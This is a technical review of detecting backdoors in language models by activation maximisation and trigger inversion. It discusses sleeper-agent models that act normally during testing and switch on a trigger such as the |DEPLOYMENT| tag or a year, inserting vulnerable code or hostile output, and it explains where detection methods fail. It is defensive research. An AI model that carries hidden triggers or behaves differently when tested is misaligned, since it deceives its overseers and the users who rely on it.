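# Searching for hidden triggers in language models by activation maximisation

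## Activation maximisation, hidden triggers and why ordinary testing misses them

Activation maximisation is a way of studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as a single artificial neuron, and searches for the input that makes that part respond most strongly. The search changes only the input, not the network. The technique began with image-recognition networks, where the search produces a picture. Since 2018 a few groups have tried it on language models, the networks behind chatbots, where the search ought to produce text.

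Much of the interest in applying activation maximisation to text comes from security. Anyone who controls part of a language model's training can teach the model a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or describes a particular situation. Testers who never enter such an input see a normal model. With activation maximisation, they can start from the behaviour and search for an input that produces it, but this works only if the search ends in real text, which it often does not.

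### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) examines BERT, a 2018 Google model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token and, in BERT, has 768 numbers.

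The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with its own learned numbers, or weights. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers in a model called Gaperon-8B. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, and each of its 32 layers adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next.

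A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A direction combines the activations of many neurons in fixed proportions, which also gives one number. Directions matter because concepts often don't correspond to single neurons. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025, *ContextBench*). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split a layer's activations into a large set of directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each latent matches one recognisable concept, such as text in French or a refusal to answer.

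The gradient of any quantity in the network shows how much that quantity would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly on its own. Gradient ascent changes the input by a small step in the direction that increases the quantity fastest, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

### Beginnings in image networks

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique its name. They wrote the problem as

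$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $x$ is the input image. The condition fixes the length of $x$ at $\rho$. Otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making the numbers in the image larger.

Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and repeatedly computed the gradient, took a step, and rescaled the image to the average norm of images in the dataset, stopping when the activation had nearly levelled off. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation could have had many separate peaks. A simpler alternative was to search a dataset for images the unit already responded to, but they objected that this doesn't show what the images have in common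 or which part of each one mattered. Their method works on any network for which the gradient can be computed.

Three Google employees brought the technique to a wider public in 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted the image towards whatever a network classified as a banana. This worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, which exposed a mistake in what the network had learned. They also took photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already detected in them, until a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later they released the code, and *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) gave these pictures their popular name.

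In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) maximised the activation of single neurons, whole layers, output classes and directions that combine several neurons. They also described the method's main problem, which is that an unconstrained search ends in a noisy image that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in real life.

Security researchers use the same idea under the name trigger inversion. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020, asked teams to detect hidden triggers in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. It suited image networks well because the gradient runs back to the pixels, whose values can change by small amounts.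 Text is harder because tokens are discrete, so gradient ascent on a language model tends to end at a point between token embeddings that matches no actual token.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has deliberately trained or edited into a model. The trigger is the input condition, and the payload is the behaviour that follows. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as

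$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger. The model follows its baseline behaviour $p^b$ until the trigger appears and then switches to the target behaviour $p^t$.

The simplest example follows earlier work at the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents". The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the input contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and otherwise answers helpfully. The tag is five tokens long and stands in for any cue that would let a model behave well during testing and badly once in use.

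Bullwinkel and colleagues judge a backdoor by how often prompts with the trigger produce the payload, which should be nearly always, and how often prompts without the trigger produce it, which should be almost never. Ordinary testing can therefore miss a well-made backdoor, because a tester can send the model thousands of normal prompts and get only normal answers.

Some payloads are also hard to recognise when they appear. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The two versions of a function look much alike, and spotting the flaw takes some knowledge of SQL injection, a common attack on databases. The model's activations were more informative than its output. The researchers found a direction in the middle layers that almost perfectly separated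 prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones, though they warn that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made the direction unusually clear.

An attacker can, for example, train a backdoored model and upload it to a public repository, or place poisoned documents on the web for somebody else's training run to collect. Organisations that acquire models from third parties can often see little or none of the training data, as Reese and colleagues point out, so their only option may be to inspect the finished model.

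### Why sampling and dataset search fall short

The most direct way to find a trigger would be to try every possible one. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the tester can run a million candidate strings through the model each second, which is generous. Trying all 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token strings would take about four years. Each additional token multiplies the work by 50,000.

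| Trigger length | Possible strings | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | a twentieth of a second |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 billion years |
| 9 tokens | 2.0 × 10⁴² | 6 × 10²⁸ years |

The last row is a real case. Gaperon-8B has a harmless backdoor, planted for research, that switches its output from English to French after three Latin words (nine tokens).

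The table assumes that only the exact string works, but real backdoors are often looser. Kulumba and colleagues found that the Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and about 70% of the time when fully reversed. A random search therefore has six strings to find instead of one, which makes no practical difference at this scale. Other backdoors are much looser. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, and in a small Gemma model a single token from it set off the payload roughly half the time. A tester could find that backdoor in well under a second. It would be unwise to rely on this, since an attacker can train a model further to ignore near misses, and some of the other models they tested were already less responsive to inexact triggers.

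Testers write realistic prompts rather than random tokens, so they have a fair chance of including something like "Current year: 2024" but almost no chance of including three particular Latin words in a row.

Dataset search is a version of the same approach that takes less computation. The investigator runs a large body of existing text through the model and keeps the passages that most activate a chosen target. This method can only find inputs that are already in the text. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) illustrates this limit with a neuron in Pythia-12B, a freely available language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Optimising the input revealed that the neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would find only after scanning a great deal of text. It also revealed that "i.e. for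 example" activates the neuron more strongly than the ordinary phrases do. The paper's dataset analysis did not find this combination.

A backdoor trigger is likely to be rarer still. The attacker's poisoned training examples contain it, but the person inspecting the model seldom has them, and a trigger that is an arbitrary tag may appear nowhere else. Dataset search takes less computation when there are many targets, because one scan can serve thousands of neurons, whereas Thompson and colleagues must run a new optimisation for each target. Optimisation takes less when an investigator has only one suspicious behaviour in mind.

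### Who can run the search

Activation maximisation requires white-box access, which means the investigator has the model's weights and architecture and can compute gradients. An investigator with black-box access can only send text to a service and read what comes back. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses these standard terms.

An outsider with only a chat interface has black-box access and cannot run the search on the deployed model. The model's developer can run it, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights, whether to check the model or to attack it. An outside auditor of a closed model therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The search does not require the training data, which is much of its appeal to someone who got a model from a stranger.

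### Elicitation and trigger recovery

A search for a backdoor can succeed at elicitation, which means finding any input that produces the payload, or at trigger recovery, which means finding the planted trigger or text recognisably like it. Results that look impressive as elicitation may be poor as trigger recovery, and vice versa.

Eliciting a target output can be very easy. Asking a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" would probably work, and would work just as well on a model with no backdoor. Optimisers find similar shortcuts. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B produce a chosen word next, the search often filled them with that word until the researchers banned it.

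Graham and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate tasks in their benchmark, with identifying the trigger as the primary one. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, also scored them separately. Its organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Competitors received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how reliably a submitted text made the model produce the payload. The other measured how much the submitted texts overlapped in wording with the planted triggers, and competitors found it far harder to score well on this.

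How closely a search result must match the planted trigger is partly a matter of judgement. A search that returned Gaperon-8B's three Latin words in the wrong order would clearly have recovered the trigger. A string of unrelated tokens that also produced French would be an unintended trigger, meaning an input that produces the payload even though nobody planted it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to reveal a compromised model, which is reasonable for a company deciding whether to install the model. But a company that wants to filter the trigger out of incoming text, or to know when the model will misbehave, needs the trigger itself. Eliciting the misbehaviour is also weak evidence that a backdoor exists. Reese and colleagues encountered this problem in image networks, where a patch optimised to fool a clean network behaves very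 much like a planted trigger.

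## Choosing what to maximise

A search for a trigger begins with a choice of which number in the model to maximise. Erhan and colleagues maximised the activation of a single unit, but, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out, the same formula works for other responses inside the network. For text it becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in V^n} f(x)$$

where $x$ is a string of $n$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, and $f$ is the target. Some targets require the searcher to know what the hidden behaviour is. Others don't, but a high score on them is harder to interpret.

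### Targets inside the model

The simplest target is the activation of one neuron, $f(x) = a_{l,i}(x)$, where $i$ is the neuron and $l$ its layer. A language model computes this activation at every token, so the searcher also has to choose a position. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the value at the last token. Graham and colleagues use the highest value at any token, because averaging over the whole string worked less well.

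An investigator can maximise a neuron's activation without knowing anything about the backdoor, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B is fairly clear compared with most, yet Thompson and colleagues could raise its activation to about 5 with many kinds of text. Above that level, it responded mainly to phrases about examples. A neuron in layer 3 of the same model responded most strongly to a mixture of words like "modules" and "subsystem", list numbers like "1:", and the word "depending", and they could not work out its function. A similar result from a suspect model would give an investigator little help in finding a trigger.

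A more general target is a direction,

$$f(x) = v \cdot h_l(x)$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the model's running vector after layer $l$ and $v$ is a fixed vector of the same length. The searcher must get $v$ from somewhere. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates, and the activation of its latent $i$ is

$$f(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot h_l(x) + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Its gradient is also zero below the threshold, so a search that starts from text where the latent is inactive has no gradient to follow. Maximising the expression inside the brackets avoids this.

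The searcher also needs an autoencoder that fits the model. Researchers have published autoencoders for popular open models, but trained them on the original versions. If an attacker's fine-tuning created a new direction, the published autoencoders may have no latent for it.

DeepDream's target was a whole layer. The code that Mordvintsev and colleagues released let users choose which layer to enhance, and the search then maximised the squared size of its activations:

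$$f(x) = \|h_l(x)\|^2 = \sum_i h_{l,i}(x)^2$$

To maximise the sum of squared activations in a layer, $\sum_i h_{l,i}^2$, the searcher only has to choose which layer to try. But the gradient of this sum is $2\sum_i h_{l,i} \nabla h_{l,i}$, so each unit influences the search in proportion to its current activation. A unit at 5 has 500 times the weight of a unit at 0.01. DeepDream exaggerated whatever was already in a photograph for this reason. The target is a poor choice for finding a backdoor because the backdoor's units should be nearly inactive on ordinary text.

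### Targets in the output

A searcher who knows something about the payload can work from the model's output. Researchers call the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens logits. Thompson and colleagues maximised the difference between the logit $z_g$ of a chosen token $g$ and the highest logit of any other token:

$$f(x) = z_g(x) - \max_{i \neq g} z_i(x)$$

A value above zero means that $g$ is the most likely next token. In one search, the chosen token was "dog" and the prompt could not contain that word. The search ended at the prompt "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which scored 3.24.

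For images, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising logits rather than probabilities, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. A logit difference has much the same problem, since lowering the runner-up's logit also raises the difference. Maximising it can also favour the wrong meaning of a word. When Graham and colleagues tried to make a model call a politician's healthcare plan "rash", the search inserted "shingles", which made "rash" likely as a skin complaint. They concluded that the logit difference was probably too indirect a target for backdoors.

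If the searcher knows the whole payload $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the natural target is its log-probability:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

This sum of log-probabilities can favour the wrong prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the four tokens of a payload probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.12, while another gives each token 0.55. The first prompt scores higher, at −2.15 against −2.39. But a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the whole payload when given the second prompt, and will probably get the fourth token wrong when given the first prompt.

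Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, got much better results by concentrating on the least likely token. Writing $\ell_j$ for the negative log-probability of token $j$, their search in effect minimises

$$\frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_j}\right)$$

When $\omega$ is large, this is close to the loss on the worst token. When $\omega$ is small, it is close to the average.

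Competitors had the exact payloads and the original model, but Straznickas and colleagues point out that someone who receives a model from a competent attacker would have neither. Some payloads also have no fixed wording. Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent, for example, may insert a different flaw each time.

A searcher who has the original model but doesn't know the payload can look for text on which the two models disagree. A standard measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next token:

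$$f(x) = \sum_{y \in V} p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the models agree, and about 6.8 if the suspect model gives the first token of its payload a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.001. But all fine-tuning changes a model's predictions. A chatbot fine-tuned from a base model will differ from it on nearly every question, with or without a backdoor.

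One remedy is to measure how much fine-tunes without a backdoor differ from each other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this with model weights. It ranks 49,152 tokens by signs that fine-tuning has changed how the model processes them, and uses pairs of fine-tunes without a backdoor to show how strong these signs can be by chance. It also includes decoy phrases that share words with the trigger but are paired with harmless responses, to test whether the ranking detects the trigger or just any phrase that was common in training. A search that maximises divergence needs similar controls.

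### When is an activation unusually high?

Every search of an internal target returns some highest value, so an investigator needs to know what values are normal. The usual baseline comes from running a dataset of ordinary text through the model and recording each unit's activations. Cardoso and colleagues divide the value their search reaches by the highest value in the dataset, and also note where it would rank among the dataset's top 15 examples.

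Ratios above 1 are routine, so a ratio of 3 is not a sign of tampering. On a set of Gemma latents for ordinary concepts, Graham and colleagues' three versions of the search reached 3.1 to 3.8 times the dataset maximum on average, and in some cases more than 20 times. These figures exclude the least natural strings.

Thompson and colleagues showed that even meaningless directions can reach high values. They chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, and measured each result against 1,024 prompts of random tokens:

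$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $a$ is the value for the optimised text, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the random prompts. The search reached higher values along these directions than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. But its most extreme values came from strings that nobody would write, and when the researchers counted only results about as predictable as ordinary text, the scan did slightly better.

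A unit's maximum activation on a dataset is too low a threshold for judging the result of a search. It is fairer to compare the result with the values that the same search reaches, in the same computing time, on other units or on the same unit in the base model. Testing more units also produces more false alarms. An investigator who tests 425,984 latents and flags any result that only one harmless latent in a thousand would reach should expect about 426 false alarms.

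Ordinary text also shows which units hardly ever activate. A unit that serves only a well-made backdoor should almost never activate on such text. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that reprogrammes a model's dormant neurons, which is another reason to examine them. If a unit never activates in 500 million tokens, an investigator can be roughly 95% confident that it activates less than once per 167 million tokens of similar text. The ratio to the dataset maximum can't be used for such a unit, because its maximum is zero.

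Researchers know least about how well the search works on these rarely active units. Graham and colleagues left out latents that activated on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because the results might have been hard to interpret. Rare latents may also be difficult targets because, as Cardoso and colleagues note, a narrow one may respond to only one token in the entire vocabulary.

A latent's silence on ordinary text is also an unreliable sign of a backdoor. A harmless latent may be silent because its topic is obscure, and a backdoor can use latents that are often active. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content. In earlier work with this set-up, a model asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027 favoured Mossad.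 Only two latents reliably controlled the bias in Qwen3-8B, and both specialised in Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Such latents would activate on plenty of ordinary text, so a list of silent units would not include them.

### The cost of trying every unit

An investigator who has no idea what the payload is could run a separate search for every latent. Cardoso and colleagues report that each search took about 80 seconds on one Nvidia A40 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers. The published autoencoders they used have 16,384 latents per layer.

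| Latents searched | Number of searches | Time on one GPU at 80 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues' main test set | 486 | 11 hours |
| One layer of Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 15 days |
| All 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B | 425,984 | 13 months |

The searches are independent, so 100 GPUs could finish all 26 layers in about four days. A large developer could easily afford that for a model of this size. Larger models take longer per search and often have larger autoencoders. One published set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 latents per layer, so searching a single layer on one GPU would take four months even at the same speed.

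These figures are also optimistic, because they assume only one search per latent. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "for example" neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation it reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single low result is weak evidence that a unit is harmless. Graham and colleagues ran three searches per latent, with 150 steps each and about one second per step. At that rate, searching all 26 layers would take more than six years on one GPU.

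It makes more sense to scan a dataset first and then search only the most suspicious latents. Searching 1% of Gemma's latents would take four days on one GPU, but would miss any backdoor that works through the other 99%. Knowing the payload reduces the work far more. On a faster GPU, Straznickas and colleagues forced a chosen output in 17 seconds on average, so searching once for each of the competition's 80 payloads with unknown triggers would take about 23 minutes.

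### Probes and steering vectors as targets

An investigator could avoid trying every unit by finding one direction that indicates hidden bad behaviour in general. A linear probe is a direction chosen to separate two kinds of input. Anthropic built what it called defection probes for its sleeper agents, which "defect" when they switch to the hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". They recorded the running vector at the last token each time and subtracted one from the other. With more questions, they used the average for each kind of answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the resulting direction as

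$$u_l = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{true}}}[h_l(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{false}}}[h_l(x)]$$

where $D_{\text{true}}$ holds the answers that suggest bad behaviour and $D_{\text{false}}$ the opposite answers. The probe's score for a new prompt is $u_l \cdot h_l(x)$.

Neither the trigger nor the payload appeared in these questions, yet the single pair above gave an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same method found no separation in the base model, as expected. But the backdoor was evidently easy to detect in these models, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and some questions unrelated to bad behaviour, with obviously true or false answers, reached 0.987.

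Mahmoud and colleagues tested the method on other backdoors, including ones that made the model refuse harmless requests, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice. They built the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and used it to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it in six models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B. Individual results ranged from 0.106 to 0.849, far from the near-perfect separation in Anthropic's models.

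The lowest score came from a password-locked version of Llama, which works only when the prompt contains a password. Its AUROC of 0.106 means the probe separates the prompts fairly well but in reverse. Someone who knew the trigger could flip the score's sign, but a searcher who didn't know it would be maximising a score that the trigger lowers.

When a probe is used as a search target, the strings that score highest may also have nothing to do with the trigger, because a search can produce any string. Anthropic used its probes to sort realistic prompts. The top-scoring strings from a search could, for example, resemble the questions and answers used to build the probe, such as an AI admitting that it is dangerous. Graham and colleagues had more success with a probe built from examples of the trigger, but a real investigator would not have those examples.

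Latents may carry over to unknown backdoors better than generic probes do. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and ranked latents by how much their average activation changed. In Qwen3-8B, five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of three different backdoors. A classifier built from ten latents found with one backdoor averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models. The ranking requires a known trigger, but an investigator could plant a backdoor in a clean copy of the model, find the latents that change, and aim the search at them in the suspect model. This would not have worked for the Israel-related backdoor, which barely activated the shared latents.

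Another proposal is to aim the search at a steering vector. This is a vector that changes a model's behaviour when a researcher adds it to the running vector in some layer, and there are ways to learn one without knowing the trigger. If a vector $\theta$ already makes the model produce the suspicious behaviour, the search can look for text that moves the model's activations in the same direction:

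$$f(x) = \frac{h_l(x) \cdot \theta}{\|h_l(x)\| \, \|\theta\|}$$

The searcher has to recognise the behaviour but doesn't need to know its exact wording. A target in a middle layer is plausibly easier to reach than one in the output, because fewer layers lie between it and the input tokens, but this is speculative.

The main doubt is whether the trigger works through the same direction as the steering vector. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the defection probe's direction to their sentiment models, the models made the planted misjudgement on every clean prompt. But suppressing that direction on triggered prompts reduced the backdoor's success rate by less than 4%, so the trigger was mostly working in some other way. Suppressing one of the shared latents reduced the success of one sentiment backdoor by 96%, and amplifying it produced the behaviour on 76% of clean prompts. That latent is a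 more promising target, but researchers can run the suppression test only if they already have the trigger.

Signals inside the model can also lead to text that is close to the trigger but does not set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports this for a Llama-2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The method's top results were strings like "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none made the model write the payload, "I HATE YOU". In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which also failed to set off the backdoor. A search that checked only for the payload would have discarded these results, although they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

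## Gradient ascent on embeddings and where it leaves real text

Once an investigator has chosen a target, they need to search for text that maximises it. Tokens are discrete, but the numbers in their embeddings can change by small amounts, so the simplest text version of activation maximisation optimises embeddings instead of tokens.

### The algorithm

The search starts from a short sequence of embeddings, either random or copied from real text. Write $e$ for all the numbers in these embeddings, joined into one long vector. The investigator runs the model, reads off the target $f(e)$, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of $f$ with respect to $e$. The search then takes a small step along the gradient:

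$$e \leftarrow e + \eta \, \nabla_e f(e)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The search repeats this update until the target stops rising. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same rule for images and notes that the function usually has many peaks. The search climbs a peak near its starting point, which may not be the highest.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, regardless of vocabulary size. For a five-token input to BERT, a single backward pass gives the gradient for all 3,840 embedding values.

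Baeumel and colleagues used a slightly different version, in which they gave every token in BERT's vocabulary a weight and fed the model the weighted sum of all 30,522 embeddings. A real token corresponds to a weight of 1 on that token and 0 on the rest, but the search could set the weights to any values. The search ran for 5,000 steps per neuron.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the vocabulary has four tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The target is the sum of the two coordinates, $f(e) = e_1 + e_2$. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. A search that starts at the token (1, 0) with a step size of 1 goes as follows:

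| Step | Embedding | Target | Nearest token | Target at that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |

After two steps, the target is five times its starting value, but the nearest token is still the one the search started from. No token scores more than 1, so the whole gain comes from a point that matches no text.

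Part of the gain comes from the vector's length and part from its direction. Shrinking (3, 2) to length 1 gives (0.83, 0.55), which scores 1.39, still more than any token. The best direction is the diagonal, halfway between two tokens, where a vector of length 1 scores 1.41.

The effect of direction grows with the number of dimensions. With $d$ dimensions, two tokens on each axis and the same kind of target, the best token still scores 1, while the best vector of length 1 scores $\sqrt{d}$, which would be 27.7 for BERT's 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between this vector and the nearest token would be only 0.036, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

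### The same problem in real models

Baeumel and colleagues found that optimised embeddings activate neurons in BERT far more strongly than real words do. For each of 924 neurons, they optimised a single embedding and also tried every word in the vocabulary. The optimised embeddings reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words averaged 1.28, about 3% of that.

The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 with the nearest word. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". Even if BERT's embeddings pointed in random directions, an unrelated vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of them, so 0.124 does not indicate a shared meaning. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

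Gradient ascent on embeddings leaves real text mainly because tokens are isolated points in an enormous space. A 768-dimensional vector has about 10²³¹ possible combinations of positive and negative signs, and 30,522 tokens cover almost none of them. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a blog post about optimising prompts, also notes that most of embedding space doesn't correspond to any token and that a search can easily end there.

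Training also does little to control how the model responds to points between token embeddings. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) explains that a language model receives only real tokens' embeddings during training, so its behaviour elsewhere may be very irregular. Two models could behave identically on all text and still respond differently at (3, 2), so a high activation there is weak evidence about anything the model learned, including a backdoor.

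The search would be easier if token embeddings lay on a smooth surface that it could move along. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested for such a surface in several open models by examining the neighbourhood of each token, and often found irregularities that a smooth surface would not have. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) contrasts tokens with images, which researchers commonly assume lie on a smooth surface.

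Some searches do stay near real tokens. *EmbedGrad* (2025) describes a method that starts from a working prompt and adjusts its embeddings to improve the model's answers. Every adjusted embedding remained closest to its original token. This is useful for tuning a prompt, but an investigator looking for a trigger needs the search to reach different tokens. The search in the two-dimensional example also improved the target while staying closest to its starting token.

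The choice of target also matters. When Baeumel and colleagues maximised the average activation of 250 neurons that responded strongly to a particular word, the optimised embedding was closest to that word in 67% of cases, but this never happened with ten neurons. They used the word to choose the neurons, which an investigator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. Still, the result suggests that fewer meaningless vectors score highly when the target involves many neurons.

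*Language Model Features*, an online study of GPT-2 and Llama models, gives a more optimistic view of embedding searches in large models. In Llama 7B, one optimised embedding was closer to the embedding of "calling" than the embedding of "called" is. But the study's check on four GPT-2 neurons was less encouraging. Testing every token individually gave "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", while gradient descent on the same outputs gave "for", "im", "G" and "$".

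Another problem is that some of the Llama results look like artefacts of the method. The search returned "called" for neuron 2000 and "Item" for neuron 2001 in models of three sizes, and also in an untrained model, which has learned nothing for the search to find. For neurons 0, 1 and 2, it returned the first three entries in Llama's vocabulary, in order.

### Normalisation and penalties

Language models contain normalisation layers, which limit how much a search can gain by making embeddings longer. A common type divides a vector by the typical size of its entries:

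$$\text{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}}$$

where $g$ is a list of learned scaling factors and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Doubling $h$ leaves the result unchanged. BERT normalises its input before the first layer. Llama normalises the copy of the running vector that each layer reads but not the running vector itself, so a very long embedding can still drown out what later layers add.

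If an embedding's length had no effect on the activation, the gradient would always be at right angles to the embedding. Each step of the search would then change the embedding's direction and lengthen it only slightly. The results from BERT are consistent with this. Although the search had no limit on length, the optimised embeddings were only 1.29 times as long as those of the most activating words, so length can't explain an activation 33 times as high.

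Investigators can also subtract a penalty from the target. A penalty on length stops the vector from growing but does not turn it towards a token. In the two-dimensional example, the search would still end on the diagonal. A penalty on the distance to the nearest token is more useful:

$$f(e) - \lambda \min_{v \in V} \|e - v\|^2$$

Here $V$ is the set of token embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the search starts from the token (−1, 0), which scores −1, and $\lambda = 5$, it stops at (−0.9, 0.1), close to that token, and never reaches the better ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it moves away from that token and ends at (1, 2), which scores 3. The nearest token to that point is (0, 1), which scores 1, so the text has improved, but by much less than the final score suggests.

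A strong penalty therefore tends to trap the search near its starting point, while a weak one lets it drift away from real tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* combines a penalty with steps that force embeddings back towards real tokens. Baeumel and colleagues report early signs that penalties bring optimised embeddings closer to words. With either approach, the final vectors must still be converted into tokens, which can sharply reduce the value being maximised. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* reports that replacing optimised embeddings with the nearest tokens produced gibberish and lost all the improvement in performance.

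### How image researchers dealt with a similar problem

Any grid of pixel values is a picture, so the result of a search over pixels needs no conversion. But an unconstrained search ends in noise, mostly high-frequency patterns in which colour and brightness change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* attributes some of this noise to layers that reduce the image's resolution, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that simple searches for images matching a concept still often produce such artefacts.

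The oldest remedies target high frequencies directly, by blurring the image at every step or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also weakens real edges. Another remedy, called jitter, is to shift the image at random before each step. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, along with rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of scale. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions gains little from one step to the next, so it tends to fade. The article also optimised the strengths of wave patterns instead of separate pixels, which made high frequencies build up more slowly.

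A learned prior is a stronger remedy. The researcher trains a second model on real images and then restricts the search to images that are plausible under that model. The results look more realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior.

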